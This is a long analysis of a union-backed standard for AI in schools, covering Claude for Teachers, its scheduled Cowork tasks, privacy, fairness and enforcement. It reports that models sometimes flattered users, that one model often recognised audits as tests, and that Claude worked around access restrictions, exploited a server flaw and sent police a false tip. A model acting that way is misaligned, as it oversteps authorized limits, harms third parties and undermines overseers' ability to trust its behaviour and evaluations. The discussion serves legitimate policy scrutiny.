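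Whether a feature breaks the rule depends on what the company designed it to do. A feature that messaged teachers like a friend every Sunday evening to ask how they were feeling would probably break it. A kind reply to a teacher who mentions a terrible week would not, and Anthropic wants Claude to respond with empathy when people come to it for emotional support. Anthropic also would not break the rule if a lonely teacher came to depend on an ordinary chat assistant. Microsoft's fact sheet shortens the rule to "AI companions are prohibited", which leaves out what the feature was designed to do.

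A feature's purpose is hard to judge from outside the company. Before the Academy deploys a product, its privacy officer must confirm that companion-style features are not available to its users. The officer can do this when the purpose is obvious, as with a virtual friend that has a name and a personality. It would be harder if a team measured success by how long teachers kept chatting, because the evidence would be in internal documents. The Academy can request the privacy assessment that a company must complete before it activates a material new feature, but the Standard gives the Academy no general right to see how the company sets its targets.

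The Standard has no rule on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy can make an assistant more appealing as a confidant and less useful as a critic. Anthropic examined 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance on their own lives. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and gave praise that matched the merit of the idea. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (as quoted in Willison, 2026).

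These figures do not measure how often Claude flatters a teacher about a lesson plan. The result for relationships may be a better guide to how Claude responds when a teacher describes a dispute with a principal or a parent, since Claude hears only one side. A classroom version of the study would test whether Claude drops a sound criticism of a lesson because the teacher objects.

Anthropic could not run that study on chats from districts that have adopted the Standard, because Principle 3 forbids companies from using those data for research. It would need test conversations, or teachers who agreed to join a separate study. Even a very low rate of sycophancy would not rule out emotional reliance, since a person can come to depend on a frank assistant.

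### Self-harm, abuse and other high-risk content

A company must evaluate its safeguards for self-harm, suicide, sexual content, abuse, violence and other high-risk topics likely to come up in schools. The evaluation must include crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The Standard sets no pass mark, does not specify how often the company must repeat the evaluation, and does not expressly require it to publish the results.

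A company could therefore find its safeguards weak and still have carried out the evaluation. The Academy has some protection against this, because it must review a product's safety controls and crisis protocols before using the product and review any changes every year. A district that adopts the Standard does not automatically get the same review, but it could ask Anthropic for the same material before signing.

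Anthropic was testing for several of these risks before it signed. It publishes the results in system cards, its reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and has devoted separate parts of a card to child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's results on child safety and mental health as comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic had earlier found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on child safety and user wellbeing. The results seem stable, but a school also needs to know how often Claude responds well.

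There is such a figure for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, hugobowne's notes on that model's system card, reports that the model responded appropriately in 94 percent of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64 percent for Opus 4.6. The notes attribute the improvement to updated graders that checked whether Claude referred people to crisis services, so part of the gain may reflect a change in scoring.

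Anthropic reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, did worse than earlier models in some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. This is a reasonable fix for teachers using the app, but other tools may run on different instructions. Schools would learn the most from tests of Claude for Teachers as teachers use it, including Claude Code and Cowork.

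Teachers also bring Claude their students' crises. For example, a teacher might upload 24 exit tickets on fractions, one of which says "I don't want to be here anymore". A test in which a user discusses their own thoughts of suicide does not cover this case. Claude might score the fractions and ignore the sentence, or it might respond as though the teacher were in danger. The teacher needs Claude to flag the ticket prominently and recommend contacting the school counselor at once. If the tickets have no names, only the teacher can work out who wrote it, and any delay is more serious if Claude processes the tickets after the teacher has gone home.

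Safeguards that block too much would also cause problems. A health teacher may need a lesson on suicide prevention, and an English teacher may need questions about a novel that depicts abuse. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. But in longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance, a subject that overlaps with one of the Academy's five prohibited uses.

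A model may also behave better in tests than in real use if it can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, the model's internal signals suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent.

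Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audit was general, so the figure does not show that the self-harm results are wrong. But a scripted conversation about suicide could be fairly easy to recognize as a test. An evaluation for schools should therefore check whether Claude responds equally well when the warning sign is buried in ordinary classwork.

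### Notices and age controls

The product must make clear to students and educators that they are using AI. One notice at the start of a session is enough if the user stays in a clearly identified AI product. The product must also provide "clear, age-appropriate notices that AI outputs may be incorrect". An inspector could check both requirements by opening the product.

The Standard does not require either notice to appear on material used outside the product. A teacher who opens Claude for Teachers already knows that it is AI, but a student who receives a worksheet drafted by Claude may not know that AI was involved. A general warning about errors also gives the teacher little idea of where to look. When the planning skill has worked without the standards database, it adds a more useful footer that identifies a specific part of the lesson to check.

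Districts can turn products on or off and set tighter limits for students under 13, using age records that the districts may keep themselves. These controls have less effect now because Claude for Teachers has no student accounts. A district could still use them to give high school teachers access before elementary teachers.

Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, although the Standard allows student products. If Anthropic offered a student product, several duties would become much more important. The company would have to write its error warnings for children as well as adults, and the ban on prolonging students' engagement would apply to conversations that Anthropic currently does not allow. Crisis protocols would matter most, because the first sign that a student was in danger might appear in a conversation with Claude that no teacher was reading.

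Until then, the rules protect students mostly through what teachers give them or decide about them. For example, the ban on knowingly false content affects students through worksheets, and fairness testing could affect them through essay scores. The companion ban and the notices apply directly to teachers.

### Documents that Anthropic has to publish

The plain-language explanation that Principle 4 requires must describe how the products work and where they fail, and summarize the data used to train the models. The company must update this explanation whenever the product changes substantially. The company must also publish a model card, system card or similar document that describes the products' capabilities and limitations and how people can oversee them.

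Anthropic's existing system cards probably meet part of this requirement. They cover models such as Opus 5.5, but not the skills and connectors that Claude for Teachers adds. A model can do well on general tests and still produce poor answer keys when it follows a particular skill. The constitution describes the behavior Anthropic wants, not how often Claude falls short of it, so it does not fill this gap.

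A card for Claude for Teachers could report how often its answer keys contain mistakes, how closely its essay scores match those of experienced teachers, and how lessons change when a district leaves the standards database switched off. It could also include the scores from the Learning Commons tests. The Standard does not require any of these figures.

Anthropic also offers a course, AI Fluency for PK-12 Teachers, created with Teach For America. The course covers which classroom tasks suit AI and how to use it responsibly with students. Anthropic wrote the guidance to apply to any company's model, so it does not replace an account of Claude's own weaknesses.

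Keeping the documents current will take some work. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and the card for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, the day before the unions announced the Agreement. The Standard does not settle whether a new model counts as a substantial change to the product. It should count, at least when teachers use the model for lessons or scoring, because a new model may make different mistakes even if the product looks the same.

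The guide and list of common questions for families under Principle 7 have less legal force. Anthropic must meet with the Academy to discuss drafts, consider its comments in good faith, and review the materials with it every year. But under the Standard, the materials are general information, not promises about the product, and districts and families cannot enforce that part of the contract. If the guide wrongly assured parents that Claude could not score essays, a parent would have no claim under Principle 7.

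Anthropic commits a material breach if it fails to provide a required transparency document or evaluation, and the Academy may then pause or refuse deployment, subject to the company's chance to fix the problem. A breach would be much harder to prove if Anthropic published a card on time but described failure modes in a single vague paragraph.

### Fairness testing and the equity study

The fairness rule in Principle 4 seems to be missing a word. It requires a company to "conduct regular fairness testing results across diverse education populations", which could mean only that it must run tests or that it must also publish the results. The Academy's annual checklist includes a review of the results, so the Academy at least expects to see them. Under Principle 8, the Academy can also request documentation with aggregated performance data, which the company must share within 30 days.

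Principle 8 requires a company to test its tools across diverse student populations. If the company finds that a tool performs materially worse for students of color, students with disabilities or English learners, it may deploy the tool only if it discloses the known limitations and presents a plan to fix them.

Bias tests for a teacher product should measure how its output affects students who never use it. A good test would ask Claude to score essays of similar quality by native speakers and English learners, or to write behavior plans for students who differ only in name, a method that has exposed apparent bias in other companies' tools. Anthropic's published tests are more general. They cover political even-handedness, on which Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Opus 5, and reliance on social stereotypes, measured with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A model could pass both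 and still score English learners' essays too harshly.

Privacy rules make this testing harder. Principle 1 bars companies from using school customers' data to benchmark their models, so Anthropic cannot take real essays from districts and compare Claude's scores by race or disability. It can use public or licensed collections of student work, or artificial examples it creates without school data. Artificial essays are easier to obtain, but they may lack the kinds of mistakes real English learners make.

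The most demanding commitment is to fund an independent, peer-reviewed study within 12 months of how AI products in schools perform for different groups of students. The Academy or an independent academic institution selects the researchers, who control the questions, methods, conclusions and publication. Anthropic's scientists may advise them, but the company may not choose or remove researchers, or edit, delay or suppress their findings. As written, these terms make the study far more independent than Anthropic's Detroit pilot.

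Anthropic must "fund" the study within 12 months, but the researchers may not have to finish it by then. If the period began on 10 November 2026, Anthropic could provide the money in November 2027, and peer review could delay publication until after the Agreement's two-year term ends. The study must also concern "AI products used in schools", which need not be Anthropic's own. One study could usefully compare Claude with Microsoft's tools, but another could include very little about Claude for Teachers.

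Only the Academy and the AFT can enforce the duty to fund the study, and they must use the Standard's own procedure for resolving breaches. A district cannot enforce it even after adding the Standard to its contract. This makes some sense for a national study that no single district commissions, but a district worried about how Claude treats its English learners has to rely on the union to press for the research.

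### What the Agreement adds to Anthropic's existing practice

| Subject | Anthropic's practice before the Agreement | What the Agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Honesty standards in the constitution | A contractual ban on systems designed to produce content the company knows is false |
| Companion-style features | No ban in the K-12 terms | A ban covering all users, including teachers |
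| Self-harm and other high-risk content | Tests reported in system cards | A duty to evaluate safeguards for topics likely to arise in schools |
| Age | A minimum age of 18 | Controls by grade, age and use |
| Documentation | System cards for models | Public documentation for educational products |
| Fairness | General tests of political and social bias | Tests across student populations and an independent study |

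The union may also deserve credit for some of the earlier practice. Anthropic was already working with the AFT by July, which could explain some of its privacy terms. That work is less likely to explain the constitution, published in January, or Anthropic's self-harm tests, which it also used on general models.

The main gain on these subjects is that a district can hold Anthropic to some practices that were previously voluntary. Anthropic can still rewrite the constitution or drop a test from its next system card, but once a district has added the Standard to its contract, Anthropic must evaluate its self-harm safeguards. The contract requires the evaluation but not a good result, so a district that had also negotiated a minimum level of performance would have a stronger case if Claude's responses to students in crisis became worse.

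A teacher with an individual account has no such contract. That may make little practical difference for honesty and self-harm, because the model and much of its training are the same. It makes a greater difference for companion-style features, which the K-12 terms do not ban.

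## What Claude may do without a teacher present

When Claude drafts a worksheet in the chat, a teacher has to open it before a student sees it. Cowork can do some of the steps in preparing materials without the teacher. In Anthropic's July tutorial, a teacher hands Cowork a whole job, such as building a set of lesson materials or revising files already on the computer, and comes back to finished slide decks, student packets and exit tickets. A teacher can also schedule a job to repeat every school day. A clause in Principle 4 covers this kind of work and should apply to Cowork if the Standard covers Cowork.

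### What counts as an action

The National Academy for AI Instruction defines an action-taking feature as one that can start, approve, send, change or carry out something for a user, online or offline. The definition excludes features that only produce information. The examples in Principle 4 are sending messages, submitting work, changing settings, accessing third-party systems, and making purchases or commitments.

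Writing a lesson plan in the chat is not an action in this sense, but changing the saved copy through Cowork probably is. Access to third-party systems is a broad category that includes looking up a state standard in the Learning Commons database, so the same list covers a harmless lookup and spending the district's money. The Standard singles out "externally consequential" actions only in its rules for students, and it does not define the term.

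### Stricter rules for students

A school must be able to disable every action-taking feature for its student users. If students may use the product, any feature that acts for them outside the company's own systems and has consequences there must also be off until an administrator turns it on. For example, a feature that submitted a student's application to a summer program would have to be off by default, but one that rearranged the student's notes inside the product could be on.

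Safety tools that detect bullying, self-harm or threats are exempt and may be on from the start, as long as they take no externally consequential action without human review or school-approved controls. For example, such a tool could flag a worrying message for a counselor, but it could not contact the police on its own unless the school had approved controls for that.

Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so these rules currently have no effect on it. The end of the clause matters more for teachers.

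### Whether the final conditions cover teachers

The last sentence allows "any such capability" only with the school customer's explicit approval, scoped permissions, appropriate human oversight and complete audit logging. "Such" could refer to every action-taking capability or only to those that act for students.

The context somewhat supports the narrow reading. The rules on defaults concern students, and the Academy's deployment checklist puts approval, permissions, oversight and logging in the same item as the student controls. The narrow reading also gives the default rule a clearer purpose. If every action-taking feature needed explicit approval anyway, requiring some student features to be off by default would add little.

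The wording favors the broad reading. "Any such capability" more naturally refers to the clause's opening words, "any agentic or action-taking capability" that acts for "a user", because the default rule refers to "features" instead. The sentence before the clause, which forbids AI systems to exceed their authorized limits, isn't limited to students either. The National Academy for AI Instruction's form for the products it uses itself lists "autonomous action-taking without approval" as a prohibited use, even if the Academy marks the intended users as "educators only".

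The broad reading seems somewhat better, particularly because the Standard's guiding principle is to protect both educators and students when in doubt. But Anthropic could defend the narrow reading, so a district would do better to add a sentence to its own agreement applying the four conditions to staff accounts.

On the broad reading, the district must approve Cowork's actions, so a teacher could not authorize them alone. Anthropic already works this way for connectors on district accounts, which are off until an administrator turns them on. Scoped permissions might let Claude read one folder of exit tickets but not the teacher's email. The Standard does not define "appropriate" oversight, which could be looser than the "meaningful human review" that Principle 4 requires for decisions.

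Audit logs help a school trace a mistake but don't prevent one. The Standard's technical addendum sets a minimum of 180 days for keeping data access logs. A company that applied the same minimum to logs of actions could delete the record of an early September message by early March, well before the school year ends.

None of the four conditions protects a teacher with an individual account. Under Anthropic's K-12 terms, the customer is "responsible for all activity under its account", and on an individual account the customer is the teacher. That wording is broad enough to include what Claude does on a schedule, though the drafters may have been thinking of stolen passwords, since the next sentence is about compromised accounts.

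### Exit tickets at 4 p.m.

Anthropic's launch announcement says "Claude works while you drive home," and the company's example of this unattended work is fairly modest. A teacher sets up a task once, and at 4 p.m. every school day Claude reviews the day's de-identified exit tickets, works out what students mastered and adapts the next day's plan.

Suppose the fourth-grade teacher uses this for a unit on comparing fractions:

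| Stage | What the teacher decides | What could go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the task | Which files Claude uses and what counts as mastery | A vague instruction leaves Claude to decide what mastery means |
| Before 4 p.m. | Which tickets to include, after removing names | Tickets are missing, perhaps from students who didn't finish |
| 4 p.m. | Nothing | Claude misreads an answer or mistakes a lucky one for understanding |
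| The next morning | Whether to teach the new plan | Claude has removed something the class still needed |

Claude makes the most important judgment, whether the class has understood, at 4 p.m. with no teacher involved. Suppose students have to pick the larger of 5/6 and 2/3 on Monday's exit ticket, and 20 of 24 pick 5/6. Claude concludes that the class can compare fractions and replaces Tuesday's number-line review with word problems. But a student who always picks the fraction with the bigger numerator would also get this question right, and would then wrongly pick 3/8 over 1/2. On Tuesday morning the teacher opens a sensible-looking lesson on word problems. To notice the error, the teacher would have to remember the old plan and wonder why the review was missing.

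A teacher who marked the tickets by hand could make the same mistake, but would have seen all 24 pieces of work and might have noticed an odd drawing or explanation. The changes can also accumulate. If Claude adapts the plan every afternoon from Monday to Thursday, Friday's lesson reflects four rounds of edits. Each may have looked reasonable, but together they may have taken the unit far from what the teacher designed.

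The teacher can reduce this risk when setting up the task by asking Claude to keep the old plan, list each change with the evidence for it, and report how many tickets it read. Spending a few minutes on that list and checking some of the tickets would be a fair review. Without the list, the teacher has to compare two plans and reread the tickets, which is most of the work the schedule was supposed to save.

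The opening rule of Principle 4 raises little difficulty here, as with any lesson draft. If the four conditions cover teachers, the district would also have to approve the feature and limit what Claude can access, and the product would have to log the changes.

### Messages to families and posted grades

The risks are greater if Claude also messages the families of the four students who got the question wrong. De-identified tickets are no longer enough, because Claude needs the name of the student who wrote each one and the family's contact details. The district would have to authorize that use of student data, and Claude would need access to an email or messaging service.

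The teacher's last reliable chance to prevent an error also comes much earlier with automatic messages than with the lesson plan. It may be the day in September when the teacher set up the task, rather than the next morning. If Claude misreads one student's handwriting, a parent could be told at 4:05 that the child is struggling with fractions, and the teacher could apologize but not take the message back.

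Anthropic's tutorial describes a safer arrangement for family emails, in which Claude drafts each email and the teacher reviews it and decides what is right for the families. A scheduled task could work the same way, leaving four drafts for the teacher to send, and would be almost as convenient.

Posting grades also requires Claude to identify students, and it changes a school record. The Academy's ban on automated grading applies if nobody reviews the scores. The teacher can correct a wrong grade later, but families will already have seen it if the gradebook notifies them automatically. Exit tickets mainly help a teacher plan and often don't need grades, so the simplest precaution is to give Claude no write access to the gradebook.

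### Unintended actions on real websites

Permissions and instructions protect a school only as far as Claude follows them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on the data it could access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

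Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It notified the agencies and began changing its training to make such behavior less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

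According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In a scheduled classroom task, the restriction might be a locked folder. Claude ought to stop and leave the teacher a note, but it might instead find another copy of the tickets, perhaps one with the students' names still on it.

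The best-known case is weaker evidence that Claude ignores limits, because the limits it was given were incomplete. In July, Claude sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A busy teacher writing instructions for a daily task could easily leave a similar gap. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks after Claude sent it, and a school could also learn of a problem late if nobody reads its logs, even if they are complete.

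These cases came from testing and internal use, not classrooms, so they don't show how often Claude for Teachers would do something similar. They do give a district reason to withhold access to a system rather than tell Claude not to use it. Claude is much less likely to send an email if it cannot reach the email system than if it has access and is told not to use it. Technical limits can also fail. In some of the cases, Claude got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

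The Standard's rule that AI systems must stay within their authorized limits does not depend on what the company knows or intends, unlike its rule on false content. If Claude exceeded its permissions on an account the Standard covers, Anthropic could be in breach even if it had tried to prevent this.

### Who controls new features

Cowork was still a research preview in July, so a district that approves it now may find that it can do more by spring. Principle 9 governs such changes and, despite its opening words about "educators, not vendors", leaves the controls to administrators. A company needs to provide notice and a way to manage settings before it activates a new feature that involves any of the following:

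- new ways of collecting or processing data
- new autonomous actions
- material changes to how the AI operates

The Standard's definition of an educational product lists "students, educators and administrators" as separate groups, though one could argue that administrators are educators too, and many of them once taught. The AFT said in its September release that the Microsoft agreement "hands parents and educators control", while Microsoft says in its fact sheet that "customers control material new features". Microsoft's description is closer to the text, which gives parents no control over features.

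It makes sense to leave the main switch with administrators, because the district is responsible for student records and its technology staff are better placed than most teachers to judge whether a new feature is secure. The arrangement works less well for questions of teaching, such as whether Claude should adapt lesson plans overnight. Under the Standard, a district may ask its teachers before it decides, but it doesn't have to.

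The notice may come by email, through an administrative portal or on a website, depending on the customer's agreement. It goes to the customer, so a teacher may first learn of a feature by seeing it on the screen. Principle 9 sets no minimum notice period. The Academy's checklist refers to "required 30-day notices", which may be left over from an earlier draft. Anthropic's K-12 terms provide in most cases for 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but not of changes to the product.

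The limit on mid-term changes in Anthropic's Public Sector Addendum also concerns the contract terms. It probably would not apply if Anthropic added a feature without altering the district's rights, raising the price or reducing security or functionality.

Principle 9 also doesn't require new features to start switched off. A company could email a district on Monday and activate a feature on Tuesday, and it would stay on if the administrator missed the email. Under one reading of "any such capability," the four conditions cover teachers, so a new action-taking feature would need the district's explicit approval before any teacher could use it. Under the other reading, the conditions cover only students, so the email and an off switch would be enough for a feature teachers use.

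Administrators can get some information before they decide. The company must complete a privacy assessment before it adds a material new feature, and also before it adds new "agentic authority" that is likely to increase risks to students. Administrators can request the relevant documents, subject to confidentiality. The company follows its own standard practices for the assessment, so its thoroughness may vary. The plain-language guide that Principle 7 requires must also explain which features are on by default and what administrators can control. Teachers can read the guide too, because the company must publish it.

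On a district account that the Standard covers, the controls divide roughly as follows:

| Feature or change | What an administrator can do | What a teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| New action-taking feature | Switch it on or off | Choose not to use it |
| Connectors | Decide which ones staff may use | Leave an available one unconnected |
| Memory between sessions | Switch it off, or have Anthropic do so | Use Claude without it |
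| Material change to how Claude works | Switch it off, at least on paper | Ask the administrator to switch it off |

The last row could be hard to apply. If a new model counts as a material change, a district could claim the right to refuse it, but Anthropic would then have to keep an older model running for that district. The Standard does not explain how this would work.

Teachers have most of their choices because the features are optional. A teacher who distrusts scheduled tasks doesn't have to set one up, unless the district requires it. But a teacher can't opt out of a change to how Claude scores every essay, and may not know about it.

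A teacher with an individual account can choose connectors and schedule tasks without an administrator's approval. That teacher has more day-to-day control over what Claude does, but no right under the Standard to advance notice of new features.

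## Who can enforce the terms and what a teacher can do

Suppose an update lets Claude write essay scores into a district's gradebook, with no step where a teacher can see or change them. A fourth-grade teacher finds out when a parent emails about a low mark. Anthropic would probably have broken the human review rule, but the Standard gives the teacher no way to bring a claim. The district could bring one if its contract includes the protections, and so could the Academy.

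### When a district complains

A district that has added the protections to its contract can enforce them itself. In the copy of the Standard that Microsoft signed, the National Academy for AI Instruction leaves the remedies to the district's agreement with the company, including the right to terminate for a material breach the company fails to fix and the right to seek damages. For Anthropic, the practical details are therefore in its K-12 terms.

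Under Anthropic's terms, the district sends a written notice describing the breach, and Anthropic has 30 days to fix it. If Anthropic does so, for example by adding a review screen, the district can no longer terminate for that breach. It can still seek compensation for harm already done, but the two sides must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally. After that, either can take it to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. Anthropic's Public Sector Addendum drops arbitration for public districts whose state law prohibits it, and applies the law of the district's own state.

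The terms also cap what the district can recover at the greater of $100 and the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. A district on the free offer that has paid for no extra usage could recover at most $100, even if its teachers had to re-mark 3,000 essays. State law might override the cap. A district could also ask for a higher cap when it adds the protections, but the Standard does not require Anthropic to agree.

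The right to terminate also adds little on a free account, because a district can already stop using the product whenever it likes and Anthropic would lose no revenue. Anthropic may still care about losing a large district, because the district could become a paying customer later and other districts would notice.

A court order could be more useful than damages. The K-12 terms leave both sides free to ask a court to make the other do something or stop doing it. The Standard likewise allows a district to seek an urgent order, without waiting for the company to fix the problem, where this is reasonably necessary to prevent or limit any of the following:

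- ongoing material harm
- unlawful use or disclosure of school data
- prohibited AI training
- a material threat to student safety or security

A leak of student records would easily qualify. Unreviewed grades are a harder case, since a judge might ask why the district's administrator did not just switch the feature off.

The Standard lets a district add the protections to its data privacy agreement, its license or a separate addendum. Anthropic's data processing agreement is probably the best place for them, because it overrides the K-12 terms if the two conflict and lets the district audit Anthropic's compliance with it, normally once a year. The district generally pays for the audit, though, and may use the results only to confirm compliance or meet regulatory requirements, which could make them difficult to use in a claim for damages.

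### When the Academy complains

The Academy can enforce the Standard without waiting for a district. Anthropic owes its product commitments to customers that have opted in, so the Academy's case would be strongest if the affected district had opted in or if the Academy used the feature itself. The Academy has no access to districts' accounts, so it would need teachers or administrators to tell it that Claude was posting grades without review.

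Principle 5 then sets out a process:

1. The Academy alleges a breach, and the two sides discuss a remedy in good faith.
2. Anthropic fixes the problem within a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances".
3. If they disagree about the breach, the deadline or the fix, senior representatives of both sides consult.
4. If a material or repeated breach remains unresolved, the Academy or the AFT may revoke Anthropic's participation in the Standard and pursue other remedies, including damages.
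5. The Academy and the AFT may announce the revocation, normally after giving Anthropic at least five business days to comment on the statement.

The weak point in enforcement is the time a company has to fix a breach. In the copy Anthropic signed, the opening of the Standard lets the Academy end a company's participation immediately if the company does not cure a material breach "within the period set forth in Principle 5". But in Microsoft's copy, Principle 5 sets no number of days, and the period depends on the problem's complexity and risk and on how long a fix reasonably takes. If the company has started work and is pursuing it diligently, the Academy may not revoke its participation just because the work is unfinished.

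Some flexibility makes sense, since biased essay scoring may take much longer to correct than a missing review screen. But the Standard sets deadlines elsewhere, such as 30 days for fixing the most serious flaws that security testers find. It could also have required a company to suspend a faulty feature while working on a fix. Without such a rule, the Academy would have to negotiate a suspension or ask a court for one. The Academy may seek urgent orders on the same grounds as a district.

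The process also has no neutral decision-maker. If the senior representatives cannot agree, the Academy can revoke Anthropic's participation on its own judgment, and either side could then go to court. The law of the state where the Academy is located, presumably New York, would apply.

Revocation would mainly damage Anthropic's reputation. The company would have to stop presenting itself as a participant and note the termination on its public trust page, along with the union's statements, which must be accurate and may not present a disputed allegation as settled. For a company trying to win over schools, a public break with the AFT could cost far more than $100. Revocation would not switch Claude off in any district or release Anthropic from protections already in districts' contracts.

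### How the Standard can end

Microsoft's copy lets the company leave before the two-year term is up, without giving a reason, on 60 days' written notice. If Anthropic's copy has the same clause, Anthropic could leave while the Academy was still deciding whether to revoke its participation. It would then not have to post the notice on its trust page, because that duty applies only to a company that the Academy or the AFT removes. The union could still tell the public why it thought Anthropic had left.

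The list of permanent obligations includes the bans on training with school data and selling it, but not the human review rule. If a district has added that rule to its own contract, it should still apply after the Standard ends, because the contract is separate. A district that has not requested the protections by then could lose the right to do so, which is a good reason to ask early, even if the district has no complaint about Claude.

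Under the K-12 terms, Anthropic can end the contract that contains the protections on 30 days' notice, for any reason, if the customer is a private school or an individual teacher. Under the addendum, Anthropic may not cancel a public district's orders without cause.

### What an individual teacher can do about Anthropic

The Standard describes remedies for school customers, the Academy and the AFT, but none for teachers. A teacher could try two arguments. First, the definition of "Academy" includes its educators, so an educator who trains there might claim the Academy's right to enforce. Second, the Standard exists to protect educators, among others, and rules out enforcement by outsiders only in certain provisions, such as those on the family guide and the equity study. A lawyer could argue that the people protected by the other commitments can therefore enforce them.

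Neither argument looks strong. The definition seems intended to protect people who use the Academy's accounts, not to let each of them sue in its name. Principle 5 also lists in some detail who can enforce the terms, which suggests the drafters left teachers out deliberately.

The Standard addresses lawsuits by users only to protect the union from them. The company must defend the Academy and the AFT, and pay any damages a court awards, if a district or its "end user" sues them over harm arising directly from the product. If a teacher sued the AFT over something Claude did, Anthropic could therefore control and pay for the defense.

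A teacher with an individual account has a direct contract with Anthropic and can enforce its promises, including the ban on training models with the teacher's content. A colleague on a district account may have the Standard's stronger protections but has to rely on the district to enforce them. The direct contract is worth little money, however. It applies the same $100 cap, sends disputes to arbitration and bars class actions, so a thousand teachers with the same complaint would each have to pursue it separately.

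In practice, a teacher can do more by reporting a problem to someone with the power to act on it:

| Problem | Where a teacher can take it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude acts without allowing review | The district's administrator, with the date and a copy of the output | The district switches off the feature or sends a notice of breach |
| Biased or harmful output | Anthropic's reporting channel, which the Standard requires to be open to educators | Anthropic investigates, though the Standard sets no deadline for a reply |
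| The same fault in several districts | The local union or the Academy | The Academy raises it with Anthropic |
| An order from the district to use Claude | The local union | A grievance, if the labor contract covers the issue |

### Protection against the employer

The Standard does not stop a district from requiring teachers to use Claude or from overruling a teacher who rejects its work. If the fourth-grade teacher gives an essay a 4 and the principal insists on Claude's 3, Anthropic has kept its promise, because a human reviewed the score. The district has not broken the Standard either, since the Standard places no obligations on districts.

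A teacher's best protection is usually the collective bargaining agreement, the contract between the union and the district. If the district breaks it, the union can file a grievance, which in many districts can end with a decision by a neutral arbitrator. The AFT has been using its 2024 "Commonsense Guardrails" to help local unions negotiate AI clauses. The guardrails do not bind any employer, but they have shaped at least one teachers' contract, in St. Paul, Minnesota.

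According to AFT's *Bargaining for the future*, the St. Paul union asked Rob Weil for help, and he sent "pages and pages and pages" of suggested contract language based partly on the guardrails. Weil is an AFT director and the chief executive of the Academy, which enforces the Standard against AI companies. He also helps unions negotiate terms that the Standard leaves out, and he considers job protections in labor contracts necessary.

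Other unions have pursued the same goal. Education Week (2025) reported that the National Education Association, the larger of the two national teachers' unions, voted to develop model contract language on job protection, data collection, ethical use and training. Negotiations in Ithaca, New York, broke down that summer partly because the union wanted to bar the district from replacing staff with generative AI.

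In July 2026 AFT delegates voted to seek AI protections in labor contracts and hiring practices, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026). The vote supported the ten-point plan Weingarten had announced in May under the slogan "device down, eyes up, hands on". Most of the plan's best-known points, such as limits on screens and chatbots, concern students. Sparks (2026) reported that the plan also called for more research and teacher training on AI safety and privacy. The plan is a bargaining and lobbying agenda, so teachers gain an enforceable right only where a union wins one of its points in a contract or a legislature enacts it.

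### What contract clauses protect

The wording unions have proposed or won varies a good deal in strength. The Seattle Education Association's June 2026 proposal to its district is among the strongest, and would require the union's written agreement before the district uses or promotes AI systems that "eliminate, reduce, or replace work traditionally performed by bargaining unit members" (SEA, 2026).

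Teachers have traditionally planned lessons and marked essays, and Claude for Teachers is meant to reduce the time both take. Read literally, the clause would let the union veto the district's promotion of the product. But the clause was the union's opening proposal, and a district would probably try to limit it to job losses.

*Safe and Equitable Access to Advanced Technology*, a template for school districts, would require a district to engage with the union in good faith before buying or adopting a technology "that may affect an educator's professional responsibilities or working conditions in any manner". This wording is broad enough to cover almost any use of Claude, but the district could still go ahead without the union's consent. The template may also not cover individual accounts, because the district makes no decision when teachers sign up by themselves.

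The AFT's list of recent contract wins includes a 2026 memorandum covering employees at Eastern Illinois University. As AFT (2026) quotes it, the university promises that generative AI "will be used to support Employees' expertise, not replace it". The memorandum also bars the university from eliminating union-represented positions through layoffs. The promise about expertise is vaguer than the one about jobs, because a university could require professors to start from AI-suggested grades and still say it was supporting their expertise.

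Employers can also bargain to keep control over AI use. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the university rejected the union's proposed AI language and may use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns in a joint committee. A school district could take the same position.

None of these clauses clearly protects a teacher who wants to reject Claude's lesson on fractions and write another. A more useful clause would bar the district from disciplining a teacher, or lowering an evaluation, for declining to use AI output. It could also make the teacher's grade final unless someone shows an error, and count time spent checking AI work toward the teacher's workload. Unions may win workload terms more easily than control over lessons, because districts generally treat curriculum as their own decision.

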